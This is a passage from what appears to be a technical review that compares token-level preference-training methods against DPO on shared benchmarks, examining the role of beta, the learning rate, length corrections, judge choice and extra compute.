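The TPO figures in this comparison are identical to those Gu and colleagues published, so Zheng and colleagues probably copied them instead of retraining TPO. Differences in training settings could therefore explain part of the gap. CAT-PO's preliminary experiment only partly supports concentrating on a few tokens. Training on the half of the chosen tokens with the highest rewards improved on DPO, but using all the tokens, with their rewards, worked better.

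## How large the gains are when token-level methods are compared

Most of the gains reported so far come from separate experiments, each with its own model, data and settings for DPO. Four studies compare several methods on the same model and data. In these studies, many token-level methods score close to DPO or below it, and the larger gains depend partly on β, the learning rate and the judge.

### Eleven benchmarks on OLMo 3

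Dutulescu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They started every method from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model after its supervised fine-tuning, and trained for one epoch on about 209,000 pairs. The 11 benchmarks cover mathematics, reasoning, programming and question answering. All have checkable answers, so the scores don't depend on a judge model. These are averages over three runs:

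| Method | Average score | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.86 | −1.16 |
| KTO | 40.29 | −0.73 |
| AAO | 40.52 | −0.50 |
| SimPO | 40.63 | −0.39 |
| IPO | 40.66 | −0.36 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91 | −0.11 |
| DPO | 41.02 | |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 | +0.32 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99 | +0.97 |

Judging by the spread between runs, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of roughly 0.2 points, if the benchmarks vary independently. TIS-DPO's lead over DPO could therefore be chance, but GAW-PO's lead is probably too large to be explained by chance. However, the three runs may be repeated evaluations of one trained model, in which case the spread leaves out the variation between training runs.

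GAW-PO's lead is uneven across the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | DPO | GAW-PO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 45.45 | 49.81 | +4.36 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 21.36 | 24.78 | +3.42 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 71.63 | 73.52 | +1.89 |
| MATH | 68.69 | 70.35 | +1.66 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 8.33 | 7.95 | −0.38 |
| Omega 500 (mathematics) | 12.27 | 11.60 | −0.67 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 33.26 | 29.76 | −3.50 |

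GAW-PO gained about one point on each of the other four benchmarks. BBH and LiveCodeBench account for nearly three quarters of the net gain, and the average lead on the remaining nine benchmarks is only 0.33 points. The GPQA score is also lower than the model's score of 31.47 before preference training.

Some of the competing methods ran in modified form. TI-DPO ran without its triplet loss, and both TIS-DPO and TI-DPO used TDPO₂'s loss in place of DPO's. AAO ran with fixed thresholds instead of the small network that normally sets them. It scored half a point below DPO, which fits the suspicion that some of AAO's earlier gains came from that network's likelihood loss.

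### The learning rate and β

DPO and GAW-PO both used β = 0.1, but GAW-PO's learning rate was 10⁻⁵, five times DPO's. Dutulescu and colleagues took DPO's rate from the published OLMo 3 recipe, which is a reasonable choice for a baseline. However, the 0.97-point difference could have come from the token weights or the learning rate.

Both methods were also trained at the higher learning rate with seven values of β, from 0.2 down to 0.002. They behaved similarly at the higher values, so the learning rate may account for much of GAW-PO's lead in the main comparison.

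DPO and GAW-PO diverged at lower values of β. DPO did best near β = 0.02. As β fell to 0.002, DPO lost almost all of its performance, while GAW-PO kept improving and reached its best average.

A small β lets the policy move much further before the loss flattens. At β = 0.1, the two log-ratios need to differ by only 5 for the margin to reach 0.5, but at β = 0.002 they need to differ by 250. The AdamW optimizer rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the smaller β doesn't shrink the steps in proportion. At 0.002, almost nothing in DPO's loss stops it from lowering the probability of rejected responses, including the parts they share with good ones. GAW-PO roughly halves that downward push and reduces it most on tokens that resemble the chosen response.

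The effect of β is much larger than the differences between methods in the main comparison:

| Training | β | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, lower learning rate | 0.1 | 41.02 |
| GAW-PO | 0.1 | 41.99 |
| Random weights on rejected tokens | 0.002 | 44.46 |
| Equal weights of 0.489 on rejected tokens | 0.002 | 45.73 |
| GAW-PO | 0.002 | 47.82 |

Lowering β raised GAW-PO's score by 5.83 points, six times its lead over DPO at β = 0.1. Even random weights at the lower β beat every method in the main comparison. GAW-PO at 0.002 also beat DPO at its best β, but Dutulescu and colleagues show DPO's best average only on a graph, without a number, so the size of that lead is uncertain. They didn't repeat the β sweep for TIS-DPO, TI-DPO or AAO, which might also have improved at a lower β.

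Tuning may also explain part of the 2.1-point lead over equal weights. At β = 0.002, the model trained with equal weights scored 62.4 on HumanEval+, down from 68.8 before preference training, so training had evidently gone too far for code. A slightly higher β might have suited equal weights better, but the control was run only at the value where GAW-PO did best.

GAW-PO can be fragile at this setting. The original weights protect tokens that resemble the average of all chosen responses in the dataset. One variant divides those responses into groups and protects tokens that resemble the average of any group. Its overall score was about the same as the original's with four groups (47.94) and eight (47.89), but fell to 46.60 with two, almost entirely because HumanEval+ dropped from 75.4 to 63.0. Nothing in the method suggests that two groups should do so much worse on code than one or four.

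β matters on chat benchmarks as well. When Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO, changing β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.8% to 41.7%. Their own method, TGDPO, added another 2.2 points. On Arena-Hard, the two steps were about equal, at 3.7 and 3.9 points. Had they compared TGDPO only with DPO at β = 0.1, the lead on AlpacaEval 2 would have looked four times as large.

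### Re-tests by other developers

Developers have a stake in how well their new method scores, but much less reason to favor one older method over another. Comparisons between older methods are therefore the closest thing these studies have to independent replication.

Zhu and colleagues re-tested TDPO in five settings and found that it scored very close to DPO. It ranged from 1.0 point below DPO to 1.1 above on AlpacaEval 2, and from 0.2 below to 1.5 above on Arena-Hard. However, they scaled TDPO's KL term by only 0.01. If this scale is the α in TDPO₂, which Zeng and colleagues set to 0.5, the method would barely differ from DPO. In the earlier example, an α of 0.01 would lower DPO's margin of 0.5 only to 0.494, instead of to 0.2.

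Huang and colleagues kept α at 0.5 and got a very different result. They re-tested three token-level methods on two versions of Llama 3 8B, one with only supervised fine-tuning (Base) and the Instruct release. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates:

| Training | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 9.9% | 33.6% | 37.6% |
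| DPO | 22.9% | 38.5% | 49.0% | 54.0% |
| TDPO | 12.0% | 12.1% | 37.7% | 41.0% |
| TI-DPO | 9.9% | 10.1% | 35.4% | 38.7% |
| OTPO | 24.2% | 46.3% | 51.3% | 52.6% |

TDPO and TI-DPO barely improved on the starting models. This seems to be due more to the settings than to the methods themselves. For TDPO, Huang and colleagues tuned only β, from 0.01 to 0.1, and kept a default learning rate about seven times the one Zhu and colleagues had used for the same Instruct model. TI-DPO's results depended heavily on numerical precision, and the original code's mixture of 32-bit and 16-bit numbers worked much worse than the format Huang and colleagues chose. The DPO model came from Meng and colleagues, who had tuned it separately.

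On Arena-Hard, TDPO's answers to mathematics and coding questions contained more invented content than DPO's. TI-DPO's answers were longer than DPO's but less thorough, and often dealt only with the core of a request. In the OLMo 3 comparison, by contrast, TI-DPO scored almost the same as DPO. Nobody has shown which differences in setup matter most.

OTPO held up better in this re-test, though its lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was smaller than first reported. Its developers reported a 5.2-point lead with Llama 3 8B Instruct. With the same starting model, the re-test found a lead of 2.2 points, or 3.2 when Huang and colleagues averaged three repeated evaluations. On Arena-Hard, OTPO was well ahead with the Base model and slightly behind with the Instruct model. The confidence intervals from the repeated evaluations are narrow, but they cover only variation in one trained model's answers and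 the verdicts on them, not variation between training runs.

AttentionPO normally takes its token weights from the model it trains. When the Instruct model instead used token weights from the Base model, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 60.8% to 48.5%, slightly below DPO's. When the Base model used token weights from the Instruct model, its score rose from 21.6% to 27.0%. The loss and the training pairs stayed the same, so the choice of weights made a difference. The reason may be that one model's weights mark better tokens, or that one model's attention is more concentrated than the other's.

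### The results of Se-DPO

Se-DPO beat DPO by up to 12.2 points on chat benchmarks. *Se-DPO* reports these raw win rates and MT-Bench scores, with DPO's figure before the arrow:

| Model and labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ArmoRM | 40.8% → 50.6% | 36.2% → 43.3% | 8.2 → 6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, PairRM | 41.7% → 47.2% | 30.4% → 42.6% | 8.0 → 7.4 |
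| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, ArmoRM | 29.6% → 34.2% | 23.2% → 28.8% | 7.9 → 8.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8% → 44.4% | 26.4% → 29.6% | 8.0 → 7.9 |

Gains were more modest on the two smaller models, and TGDPO outperformed Se-DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3.2 and on Arena-Hard with Gemma 2. The Se-DPO experiments used LoRA for those two models, which updates a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, so this comparison also mixes two kinds of training.

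The drop in MT-Bench scores on the 8-billion-parameter model is hard to dismiss. With PairRM labels, Se-DPO averaged between 9.4 and 9.6 out of 10 on writing, roleplay, science and humanities, but only 4.5 on reasoning, 4.6 on coding and 3.9 on mathematics. The same model won 41.9% of its head-to-head comparisons with GPT-4, while DPO's won 37.5%. These results are compatible because a very bad answer loses only one comparison but can lower an average score by a lot. With ArmoRM labels, the win rate also fell, from 46.3% to 40.0%. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores may therefore reflect qualities that Se-DPO improved but not a loss of accuracy. *Se-DPO* includes no mathematics or coding benchmark with checkable answers that could settle this.

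The baseline scores in *Se-DPO* for DPO, SimPO, TGDPO and the untrained models match those of Zhu and colleagues to the last digit, so the paper probably copied them. If so, any difference between the two papers in judging or text generation would appear as a difference between methods. A large mismatch in setup is unlikely, though, because the version with frozen weights, which Zhu and colleagues had not tested, scored within about two points of DPO on both benchmarks in every setting.

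### Length corrections and the choice of judge

Se-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about 21% longer than DPO's, so its lead could partly reflect the judge's taste for length. These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct with ArmoRM labels:

| Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8% | 38.2% | 1,837 |
| SimPO | 37.0% | 41.2% | 1,825 |
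| TGDPO | 42.5% | 40.1% | 1,882 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 47.4% | 2,215 |

The length correction reduces Se-DPO's lead over DPO by only 0.6 points, and TGDPO's small lead also remains. SimPO moves from last place to second, even though its answers were about as long as DPO's on average, presumably because the correction depends on how lengths vary from one instruction to the next.

Correcting for answer length can reverse smaller differences in win rate. With Llama 3.2 3B, Se-DPO's default warm-up beat no warm-up by 1.6 points before the correction but trailed it by 0.4 after. On the Base model, AttentionPO beat DPO by 2.5 points before the correction and lost by 1.3 after. AttentionPO's 11-point lead on Arena-Hard with the same model was not corrected for length, and its answers there averaged 1,157 tokens against DPO's 921.

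The choice of judge can affect a score more than the training method does. Zhu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both ran Llama 3 8B Instruct, without further training, on Arena-Hard. Both always chose the most probable token and compared the answers with the same GPT-4 baseline. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and got 21.4%, while Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and got 37.6%. That 16-point gap is larger than most of the leads over DPO in these studies, so scores from different papers can't be compared directly, even if the benchmark has the same name.

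### Small models and labels from other models

The four studies ran benchmarks only on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Few if any of the training pairs carry human labels. The reward models ArmoRM and PairRM ranked most of the chat responses, GPT-4 graded the others, and about half of OLMo 3's original pairs used no judge. Token-level methods assume that a reader's preference often depends on a few words. But a reward model's scores may depend on quite different features, and a method that finds those features will improve the benchmark score without locating what a person would object to.

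None of the four studies measures how often its weights fall on errors that people have marked. Dutulescu and colleagues come closest. They list the errors in three rejected responses and show every token's weight, but three examples are too few to give a success rate. A researcher could run such a test in a vision-language model using the human corrections in RLHF-V. They would hide the marks, compute each method's weights from the pairs alone, and count how often the highest weights fall inside the corrected segments.

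### What the extra computation could buy

The methods differ widely in how much computation they add to ordinary DPO:

| Method | Addition to one DPO run |
|---|---|
| ADPO | Up to 6% more training time |
| Se-DPO | 7% more training time |
| AttentionPO | Two extra passes over each pair, without training |
| TPO | 39% more training time |
| TBPO | 41% to 54% more training time |
| TGDPO | One earlier DPO run |
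| GAW-PO | 63 GPU-hours to compute the weights, against 40 for a training run |
| TIS-DPO with DPO-based weights | Two more DPO runs |

A fair comparison would let DPO use the same amount of compute for tuning. The 63 GPU-hours that GAW-PO needs for its weights would be enough for about one and a half more DPO runs, so DPO could try another value of β. The compute for TIS-DPO's two extra models would be enough to try two more values. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, one such change in β improved the AlpacaEval 2 result more than their token weights did.

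GAW-PO's weights don't depend on β, so a developer who trains many times on the same dataset can compute them once and reuse them. Spread over a sweep of seven runs, computing the weights adds nine GPU-hours to each run, or about 22%. If the developer trains only once, computing the weights takes more GPU time than the training.
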